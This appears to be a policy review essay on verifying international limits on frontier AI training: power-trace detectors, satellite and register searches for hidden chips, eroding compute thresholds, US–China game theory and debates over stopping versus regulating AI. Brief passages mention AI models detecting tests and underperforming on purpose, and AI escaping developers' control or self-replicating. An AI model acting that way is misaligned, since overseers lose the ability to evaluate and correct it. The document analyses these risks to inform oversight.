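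*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated 35 measures in 2025 and found no technological hurdles for 15 of them, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and verifiably closing chip factories. Another 12 needed significant work, and the remaining eight, including monitoring through the chips' own hardware, had no working prototype.

The simplest limits are the easiest to check. An inspector can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than that it is answering customers' questions instead of training a new model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes an even simpler limit, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could verify the moratorium independently because chip factories are few and large, but all existing chips would stay in use. A slowdown that lets companies keep selling their current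 models would be much more popular, but checking it requires tools that are less developed.

### What tests in 2026 found

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent test. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detection software was trained only on examples of permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of AI training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

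In 2026, two other teams taught software to recognize training directly, and Kimpson reports that they reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy on ordinary work. When someone disguised the training in ways the software hadn't learned, detection sometimes fell below 50 percent, though one team recovered most of the loss with a second test. Kimpson's method avoids this weakness because it doesn't need examples of cheating.

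The detector must learn from recordings that contain only permitted work. If the chip's owner secretly ran training during those recordings, the detector could learn to treat training as normal and then miss it without any warning. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an owner who studies it and adapts. The experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest open models.

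False alarms could be a problem at full scale. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a data center with 100,000 chips, although that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a frontier training run would set off thousands of sensors at once, but they would then be more likely to miss small violations. A trial in a working data center, with experts paid to try to fool the sensors, would be more informative than another test on one chip.

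### Finding chips that nobody declared

All these sensors are useless at a site that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international limits on AI and conclude that the proposals focus less on finding hidden chips than on controlling declared ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

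Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment looks out of place on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose software found every larger site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government could also disguise a larger site.

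Paper records help too. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is a small share of the total but far more than anyone needs to train a frontier model.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the threshold. In the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit if each chip ran at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for a 16-chip cluster. Large clusters usually run less efficiently, so the times for them are somewhat too short.

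| H100-equivalents | Could satellites find it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | No | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless disguised | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very likely | 3 hours | 4 months |

Governments can't enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP by satellite, because a site too small to spot in satellite images could exceed it in less than two weeks. They would have to depend on registers, sales records and informers. A limit of 10^27 would be much easier to enforce, since a cheat would need either a very large site or a long time, but it would permit training runs a thousand times larger. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so governments can't set the limit just below that point. They have to choose between a wide safety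 margin and a limit that is easier to check.

A developer could also evade a limit by spreading one training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that this is less efficient and so takes more chips in total, which makes it hard to do if most of the world's chips are registered. Older, unregistered chips would weaken that protection. Scher and colleagues would also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters and ban research into this kind of training.

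### Why training is easier to limit than use

According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If one copy needs 16 chips, a cluster of 100,000 could run 6,250 copies at once. Inspectors who want to prevent training have to watch a few huge sites, but to prevent all use of a finished model they would have to watch every small cluster in the world.

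Even under the draft treaty's limit, anyone with a copy of one of the most capable open models could run it on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. These models take up about one terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. This gap is acceptable only while such models are harmless.

Deleting the dangerous model would not solve the problem either. Training a frontier model normally involves many copies of it on different chips, as well as saved versions from earlier stages. Even if the developer erased them all, it could not prove this to a rival government, and someone might already have extracted a copy from the hardware. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and thinks governments would at least have to watch the developer for leaks.

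When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they saw no obvious sign that just running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. The break-in at Hugging Face makes it less safe to assume that existing models are harmless. Governments would now need to monitor the use of models more closely than the draft describes, or accept more risk from the models companies already have.

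### How quickly does a threshold wear out?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less protective as developers find better training methods. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At those rates, a 100-fold drop would take about 4.2 years at the slow end and 1.1 years at the fast end.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10-fold drop | 100-fold drop | 10,000-fold drop |
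|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 22.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Suppose that training a catastrophically dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today. After a 100-fold drop in the compute required, it would take 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty's ban would no longer cover it. After another 100-fold drop, it would take 10^22 FLOP, which an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips can do in a week. The full 10,000-fold drop would take about eight years if the compute required fell 3-fold a year, and a little over two years if it fell 60-fold a year.

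The coalition could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Satellites begin to miss clusters below about 10,000 chips. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would fall below that size in about two years if progress is 3-fold a year, or in seven months if it is 60-fold a year. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

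This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. If restrictions cut progress from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, a 100-fold drop in the compute needed for training would take more than 11 years instead of four. The limit on training would also slow research somewhat, so progress under the treaty may be slower than the historical rates. But a single invention can speed progress well beyond the average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about 7-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at 3-fold a year.

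Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. A stop lasting decades would depend on them heavily. A short pause could do without them, because even if the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, it would fall only about 1.6-fold in six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay.

Research restrictions are harder to check than limits on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview them and track their jobs. Inspectors could also look for forbidden methods in the training runs they approve. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that developers could log their training data for reviewers to check for prohibited improvements. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed, and interviews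 with human researchers would reveal little if AI systems did the research.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates freedom of speech. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

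### The chip controls that already exist

Governments already try to control where AI chips go. The United States requires licenses to export advanced chips to China and many other countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rules. These rules restrict who can buy chips but don't limit how much training anyone may do with them. Still, officials need many of the same skills to enforce them as they would to verify a treaty, so the controls give some idea of how well verification works in practice.

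Enforcement of chip export rules is weak so far. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe an enforcement agency with a small budget and outdated technology. They think the $450 million that the Trump administration has asked Congress to give the agency in 2027 would still not be enough. Chips often pass through distributors and then small resellers around the world. Under current rules, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does unless Nvidia has reason to know that the reseller plans to divert the chips.

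Smugglers can also fool inspectors in person. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly showed inspectors fake servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had left the country. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials and test whether the equipment works. A government that wanted to cheat on a treaty would be more capable than smugglers, since it could forge documents and control access to a whole region.

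Location checks would make smuggling harder. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The server also has to know that the right chip answered. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies a chip by tiny timing differences, though the method is meant for owners who cooperate.

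Researchers disagree about how ready chip location checks are. Avellar and Grunewald think companies could introduce them in about a year, using security features that chips already have. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave hardware-based location tracking its lowest readiness rating in 2025, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that many existing chips lack the software needed to add it. Both views can be right if newer chips can support a useful check and older ones can't. The check would be good enough to catch careless smugglers before it was good enough to satisfy a rival government. It would show where a chip is, but not what it is computing.

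Export licenses also do little if a company can rent the same chips over the internet. In the summer of 2026, Avellar and Grunewald treated regulating cloud access as a future possibility. To enforce such rules, officials would need to know who is really renting the chips. Cloud providers could check customers' identities and lines of business, but a customer can conceal its identity by renting through another company.

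A future limit on training could be easier to enforce if small buyers rented AI chips. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments limit these buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent instead. The chips would then stay in a few large data centers where inspectors could find them.

### Which losses could governments reverse?

*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies four as reversible. Engineers could replace monitoring equipment that someone has learned to fool. States that refuse inspections or won't punish violations could change their minds, and the political influence of AI companies could decline.

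Six more are difficult to reverse. Governments could lose track of existing chips, or production could spread to so many places that they can't track new chips. Developers could learn to train dangerous models across many small sites, and restrictions on research could fail. The other two are society's growing dependence on AI and geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China.

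Barnett classes the remaining five as almost impossible to reverse. Two are advances in knowledge: more efficient training methods, and new approaches that don't need large training runs. The others are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can copy itself and survive without human help.

The distinction between lost chips and lost knowledge seems right. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a hidden stock becomes less useful if governments can at least track the new ones. A better training method stays useful, and nobody can withdraw it once researchers publish it. Companies can legally cause this loss by making training more efficient, which they do every year.

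Barnett doubts that anyone will recognize the point of no return in advance, because nobody can measure how many untracked chips are too many or predict a model's abilities before it is trained. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and developing monitoring tools now, even if they have no plans for a limit. If they act now and the danger turns out to be small, they will have spent money and accepted some surveillance for little benefit. If they wait and the danger is real, someone may already have a dangerous model that can run on a few chips.

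## Would rival states keep to a limit?

The United States and China might both keep to a limit on frontier AI if each feared losing control of the technology more than losing the race, and if each could check that the other was complying. Neither has offered such a limit. By early December 2026 they had agreed to discuss AI risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but none of these agreements slows development.

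### If America slows down, does China win?

The most common objection to slowing AI is that a limit in one country would give another country the lead. President Trump raised it on September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted it to stay ahead. He also thought that winning would help to deal with the risks. He accepted that some guardrails might be possible, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" "bringing up things that won't happen". Trump and his allies see the industry's own warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

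People who take the danger more seriously than Trump does can also make this objection. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but says that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

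Supporters of restraint largely agree that it is risky for one state to slow down alone. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that such a state may fall behind its rivals, and concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. The main disagreement is about whether a limit on both rivals is possible.

The longer a country keeps to a limit alone, the more of its lead it would lose. If the United States were a year ahead, a six-month delay would leave it six months ahead, while a stop with no end date would let any persistent rival catch up. Bessent says China is probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chips. If he is right, a short slowdown would be less risky for the United States than Trump suggests, although a long lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equally long lead in models.

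### Does the objection count equally against protest and technical work?

A six-month delay shrinks the United States' lead over China by the same amount whether it comes from a freeze on building permits or from compulsory audits. But only some measures can be made conditional on China acting too. Residents who refuse a data center in Ohio can't make their refusal depend on what a Chinese city does. Congress could pass a limit that takes effect only once China adopts a matching one, and voters could press a president to negotiate a mutual limit.

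The objection hardly applies to developing verification tools, because nobody has to slow down while engineers build them. The tools would also partly address the objection, since each country could use them to check that the other was complying. But they can't make China admit inspectors, and a country that used them only on its own companies would still be slowing down alone. The objection is therefore most damaging to local refusals and one-country laws.

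### When would a moratorium serve a state's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to challenge the assumption, held by many critics, that racing is always in a state's interest. It quotes an objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a US ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

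In the model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose whether to race or pause. The state that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing, which is close to Trump's view. If the winner loses control, both get −*C*. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing has no such risk, but pausing makes it less likely to win.

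Suppose *P* is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *r* is the risk from racing, and *σ* measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*))/*r* − 1.

For two evenly matched states, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, this threshold is about 1.6. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each should pause only if it expects the other to, as in the second company game described earlier. Above 8.9, each should pause even if its rival races.

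Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or the technology is more uncertain. If *W* is 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* is 1 but *σ* is 0.2, they are about 0.8 and 2.2.

Trump's argument leaves out how a gap between the states changes their incentives. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the leader would pause if its rival did, however mild the catastrophe, because it would still be ahead. The laggard would pause only if *C* were above about 3.6. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Trump says the United States is the leader, so a limit on both countries would protect the lead he wants to keep, but China would be harder to persuade.

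Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the 2023 pause letter, polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter.

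### A pause that can still win the race

The model's weakest assumption is that a state can pause and still build superintelligence first. In the model, a state that pauses has an 18 percent chance of beating an evenly matched rival that races. If both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of losing control. A pause in this sense is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium.

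Suppose instead that a racing state always beats a paused one. A state then never gains by pausing alone, because it gives up its chance of winning and the danger from its rival is just as large. Mutual pausing can still be stable, but only if losing control is worse than in the original model. The table gives the lowest *C* at which it is stable for evenly matched states, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1.

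| Risk from racing | Original model | If a racing state always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 9 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 49 |

In the original model, the estimate of the risk makes little difference, because a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. In the revised version, it matters a great deal. Two leaders who agree that losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good should accept a moratorium if they put the risk at 5 percent, but not if they put it at 1 percent. A leader who thinks the danger "won't happen" would never accept one.

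The benefit of pausing also depends on how much safer it makes AI. If a joint pause cut the risk from 15 percent to 10 percent rather than to zero, the threshold in the revised version would rise from 2.3 to 8.

The model also treats each state as one rational player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may choose short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. Voters in the United States can change that calculation by making it politically damaging for a president to ignore the danger, but Chinese citizens have much less power to do so.

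### What does China want?

Some influential people in China are worried about losing control of AI. On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable. It said that AI could then develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

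But the essay did not call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's own view more than a change of policy. Chinese AI companies are also talking about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may be more aware of the benefits of advanced AI than of its dangers.

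China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards don't necessarily slow AI development, as California's and New York's laws show. But they could give Chinese officials experience in inspecting AI developers, and any treaty would need officials with that experience.

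The Chinese public has few ways to demand a slowdown. It can't vote out the national government, which censors the media and restricts protest. Local opposition has sometimes worked. In 2007 protesters in Xiamen got a planned chemical plant moved to another city, and in 2016 officials in Lianyungang suspended plans for a nuclear fuel plant after residents protested. Late in 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns helped persuade the national government to abandon the policy, though it was also failing and hurting the economy.

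These protesters objected to things that affected them directly. A campaign against frontier AI would be riskier to organize because the Party treats AI as a national priority. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found strong support in China for regulating AI, but this puts little pressure on a government that faces no competitive elections.

China's leaders can restrict an industry without waiting for public pressure. In 2021 they limited children to about three hours of online games a week. Convincing those leaders that they are in danger too is probably the quickest way to get China to slow down. Smith (2026) writes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China has to become "properly scared". Jacob Coxon hopes Chinese researchers will reach the same conclusions he did, which would make it easier for the two countries to slow down together.

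### What have governments promised?

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have agreed to cooperate on some AI risks. In September 2026 their governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is broader than its name suggests.

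The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

He sounded more willing after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, when he said they would do "some joint guardrails". As an example, Bessent said that no major military operation should start without a human involved, and added that this had "nothing to do with competition". The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

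The dialogue could still make a later limit easier to agree on. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Barnett recommends that they also share the locations of major data centers and what their models can do. This would build trust and help each government judge how close the other was to a dangerous model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

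Other governments have made promises without the United States and China. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory could therefore keep its promises without slowing down.

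On November 23, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is not binding, and his term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue it.

### Nuclear inspections as a precedent

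Rival states have let each other inspect their most sensitive sites before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, and the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. *The Closing Window* cites these treaties as evidence that countries can accept invasive monitoring despite deep mistrust.

Under New START, each side gave the other a register of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, with an identification number for each. Each side could then make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose and showed them the covered warheads. The inspectors could count the warheads without learning how they worked. A register of AI chips with surprise inspections could work in much the same way. So could tests that show whether a developer is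 complying without exposing its secrets.

Hidden violations would matter more with AI than they did under New START. The treaty let each side deploy 1,550 warheads, so hiding 20 more would have added about 1 percent and hardly changed the balance. A single hidden AI project could be decisive if its model gave one country a large advantage or escaped that country's control. A finished model would also be easier to hide than a missile, because a government could copy it onto a few disks.

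AI would also be more expensive to restrict than missiles, because private companies make money from their chips. Inspections would have to cover these companies as well as military data centers, which governments might refuse to open. And a limit on AI has to cover more countries. Barnett thinks the United States and China could each bring their allies into an agreement, but that this would become harder if more countries developed frontier AI or fewer followed either power.

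Arms control was also slow. START talks began in 1982, and the treaty took effect in 1994. Over 12 years, better training methods could make several successive compute thresholds obsolete. Inspections can also end when relations worsen. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept inspections like these for AI today, but might if they came to see inspections as necessary to avoid a race to catastrophe. He also expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI companies would be willing to punish other countries' violations. If he is right, the main task is to persuade leaders of the danger, since they would then be willing to enforce a limit.

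### Is stopping AI easier than regulating it?

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that a worldwide stop is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level than milder limits, such as compulsory safety tests, which he says are harder to monitor and enforce. He is responding to people who propose milder limits because they think a stop is too difficult. He defines a stop as an international treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips, and he sets aside the politics of getting governments to agree to it.

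Krueger first considers how a country could know where all the chips are. This is a problem for any agreement, but it gets worse if factories keep making more chips. Someone could divert a few from each shipment or build a secret factory. If a shipment went missing in the United States, China would have to trust that the Americans had really lost it. Krueger fears that a dispute over the missing chips could quickly escalate to war.

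He is probably right about new chips, but old ones could be more dangerous after a stop than under a milder limit. If the world dismantled its data centers, a country that had hidden 100,000 chips might own most of the remaining AI computing power. Under a milder limit, the same chips would be a small fraction of the total.

Countries that keep their chips also have to agree on what to use them for. They could allow existing models and ban further training, which Krueger already considers a kind of stop. But people could still use those models to automate AI research, or make them more capable by giving them better tools and instructions. Inspectors could restrict what people ask the models to do, but a user could split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. Inspection would be even harder if the countries had to keep updating the list of permitted uses.

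If the two governments allowed new models, they would need to agree on how to test them. Krueger points out that no set of tests can show that an AI system won't escape its developers' control. Developers can also design a model to pass a particular test, and each country would prefer tests that favor its own models. The governments could require each model to pass both countries' tests, but Krueger thinks it may be easier to fool the other side's tests than to create ones nobody can fool. They might also disagree about what counts as safe.

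Finally, Krueger argues that countries would have more time to respond to a violation if nobody had chips or factories. A country with working data centers could leave the agreement and start training at once. A new model might take months to train, which is already a short time for settling an international crisis. Modifying an existing model might take days, and using one in a forbidden way could take seconds. A violator that had no chips or factories would probably need years to rebuild them, so other countries would have time to negotiate.

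This is his most persuasive point, because it doesn't depend on perfect inspections. But it applies fully only once the chips are gone. While governments were still dismantling them, a country could back out with most of its chips intact.

Arms control partly supports Krueger. The 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so after the deadline a single one would have been a violation. START allowed each side thousands of warheads, so inspectors had to count them, which was harder but worked for years. *The Closing Window* also weakens the contrast between a ban and a limit, since Barnett thinks governments need largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI as to halt it.

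### Can the politics be set aside?

One commenter objected that Krueger sets politics aside and then relies on it. Krueger expects regulation to fail because a government would choose to break its promises, which is a political choice. The commenter argued that if we may assume governments agree to a stop, we may also assume they obey the rules on testing. The commenter added that if governments' incentives to cheat count against regulation, their incentives to reject a treaty should count against a stop.

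Krueger answered that we should imagine we could put a policy in place by magic but could not control how people behave afterwards. That is a reasonable way to compare how well two policies would hold, but the commenter replied that it shows only which is easier to enforce. Someone can consistently believe that a stop is easier to enforce and that regulation is still the better bet.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments have a 5 percent chance of agreeing to a stop and a 30 percent chance of agreeing to strict tests. If agreed, the stop would have an 80 percent chance of holding and the tests 20 percent. Overall, the stop would have a 4 percent chance of success and the tests 6 percent, even though the stop is four times as likely to hold once agreed. If the chance of agreeing to a stop rose to 10 percent, its chance of success would rise to 8 percent, making it the better choice.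 Krueger's argument supports the assumption that a stop is more likely to hold, but it doesn't address how likely governments are to agree to either limit.

The technology entrepreneur Ron Bodkin thinks regulation is more promising for this reason. He wants laws that require developers to submit safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Independent reviewers would judge each case, and more dangerous systems would have to meet a higher standard. A developer without a convincing case could not release its model, and eventually could not train it.

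Bodkin agrees with Krueger that passing a few tests proves little, especially when models can detect a test and perform below their ability. He therefore calls for better evidence, and asks what would happen if AI companies spent half their resources on producing it. He would apply rules first in a place like California and to the largest companies, then extend them to other countries. He thinks the United States and China both have an interest in safe AI, and would accept such rules far more readily than they would stop making advanced chips. He also worries that a pause would push development into secret projects, whereas regulation would keep it in companies that outsiders can watch.

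Whether safety cases would slow AI depends on what evidence reviewers accept. If they demanded strong evidence that a superintelligent system would stay under control, no developer could currently provide it, so the rule would in effect stop development. With a weaker standard, development would continue and much of the risk would remain. Rival governments would also have to trust each other's reviewers, so Krueger's worry about agreeing on tests also applies to safety cases. One advantage is that a country can start requiring safety cases before its rivals do, though the stricter its requirements, the more of its lead it may give up.

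The policy researcher David Manheim agrees with much of what Krueger says but thinks he has started an unnecessary fight. Treaties and regulation deal with different problems. A country can handle fraud, discrimination and liability under its own laws, and an international body would handle these badly, but no country can end an international race by regulating only itself. Manheim sees research as a third part of the answer. Researchers can develop measurements and tools, regulators can make companies use them, and treaties can give countries a reason not to defect.

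Krueger replied that he doesn't oppose regulation either. He thinks a stop has to come before any regulation that would slow AI significantly, because with a stop in place, countries could set their own rules without worrying about falling behind. Bodkin would begin with regulation and use it to build support for stricter limits. They disagree mainly about which should come first, and about whether there is enough time to start with the weaker measure.

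## Which route needs the next person or dollar more?

The next dollar probably does more good in politics than in building tools, because at large, known data centers, inspectors could catch a violation more easily than governments could find the will to punish it. The next engineer, however, would usually do more good building tools. Neither answer settles which route matters more overall, because the more important route may already have enough people.

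### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group in Washington that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a seven-essay series, he argues that people who want to govern AI do too much research and too little persuasion. Executives who release a model early get much of the profit and glory, while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Green-Lowe thinks researchers already understand these incentives well enough, and that changing them takes political effort.

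He counted 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He worked from job titles on websites and LinkedIn and shares his list only on request, so the count is hard to check. Some researchers also brief officials, but even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional advocate, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

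Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000, but a crew of two would finish more houses if both picked up hammers. He treats the value of the whole effort as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If each grew in proportion to the number of people working on it, adding one advocate to the current 56 would raise the product by 1.8 percent, while adding one researcher would raise it by 0.5 percent. Dividing all 258 people evenly between research and advocacy would raise it by 48 percent. Additional lobbyists surely achieve less once many have visited the same office, but 56 advocates for the whole country are far from that point.

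This count is weaker evidence for the public route than it looks. Green-Lowe's advocates mostly have titles like "government relations associate" and "communications director", so they are closer to lobbyists than to protesters. He mainly criticizes abstract policy research that never mentions a particular law. When a reader defended technical work, he replied that he had "no complaints at all about technical AI research". His case for turning researchers into lobbyists doesn't extend to engineers who build sensors to detect hidden training.

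### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP ran out of money in 2025. In two years its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, and three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills. It had also written a bill that would have required licenses and independent audits for advanced AI, but Congress passed nothing like it. CAIP estimated that its policies would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion, less than 1 percent of the industry's revenue. A former employee who reviewed CAIP's record concluded that nobody really knows how much difference it made.

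People familiar with the funders mostly blamed CAIP's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early as colleagues disagreed about its direction. Other advocacy groups raised money, which supports this explanation.

Funders also had doubts about advocacy in general. A failed research grant usually just wastes money, but a clumsy campaign can turn one party against AI safety or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. A weak group might also use up the little time officials have to think about AI, which Green-Lowe estimated at 20 to 30 minutes a year for a typical congressional staffer.

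Green-Lowe blames the funders instead. He says that they mostly employ academic researchers, who don't see the value of political work, and that they evaluate grants too informally. Both accounts are probably partly true. Either way, CAIP's closure is weak evidence about whether lobbying works, since a research group with the same staffing problems might have closed too.

### Staff and money in 2026

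Advocacy was still a small field in 2026. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, estimates that AI safety governance has about 45 non-technical organizations and 500 people, and that only about a fifth of those people do advocacy. By comparison, the United Nations had admitted 3,907 organizations as observers to its climate negotiations by 2025. Companies also get far more access to officials. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

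Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 11 funders that gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expects them to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, though it counts some grants twice. It expects the largest, Coefficient Giving, to go from $400 million to $1 billion, and Longview Philanthropy from $60 million to $350 million. Most of this money probably goes to research. The former CAIP employee estimated that direct advocacy gets between 1 and 15 percent of AI safety funding, and someone familiar with the funders gave a best guess of 2.5 percent. If the share is still 2.5 percent, direct advocacy would get about $45 million in 2026.

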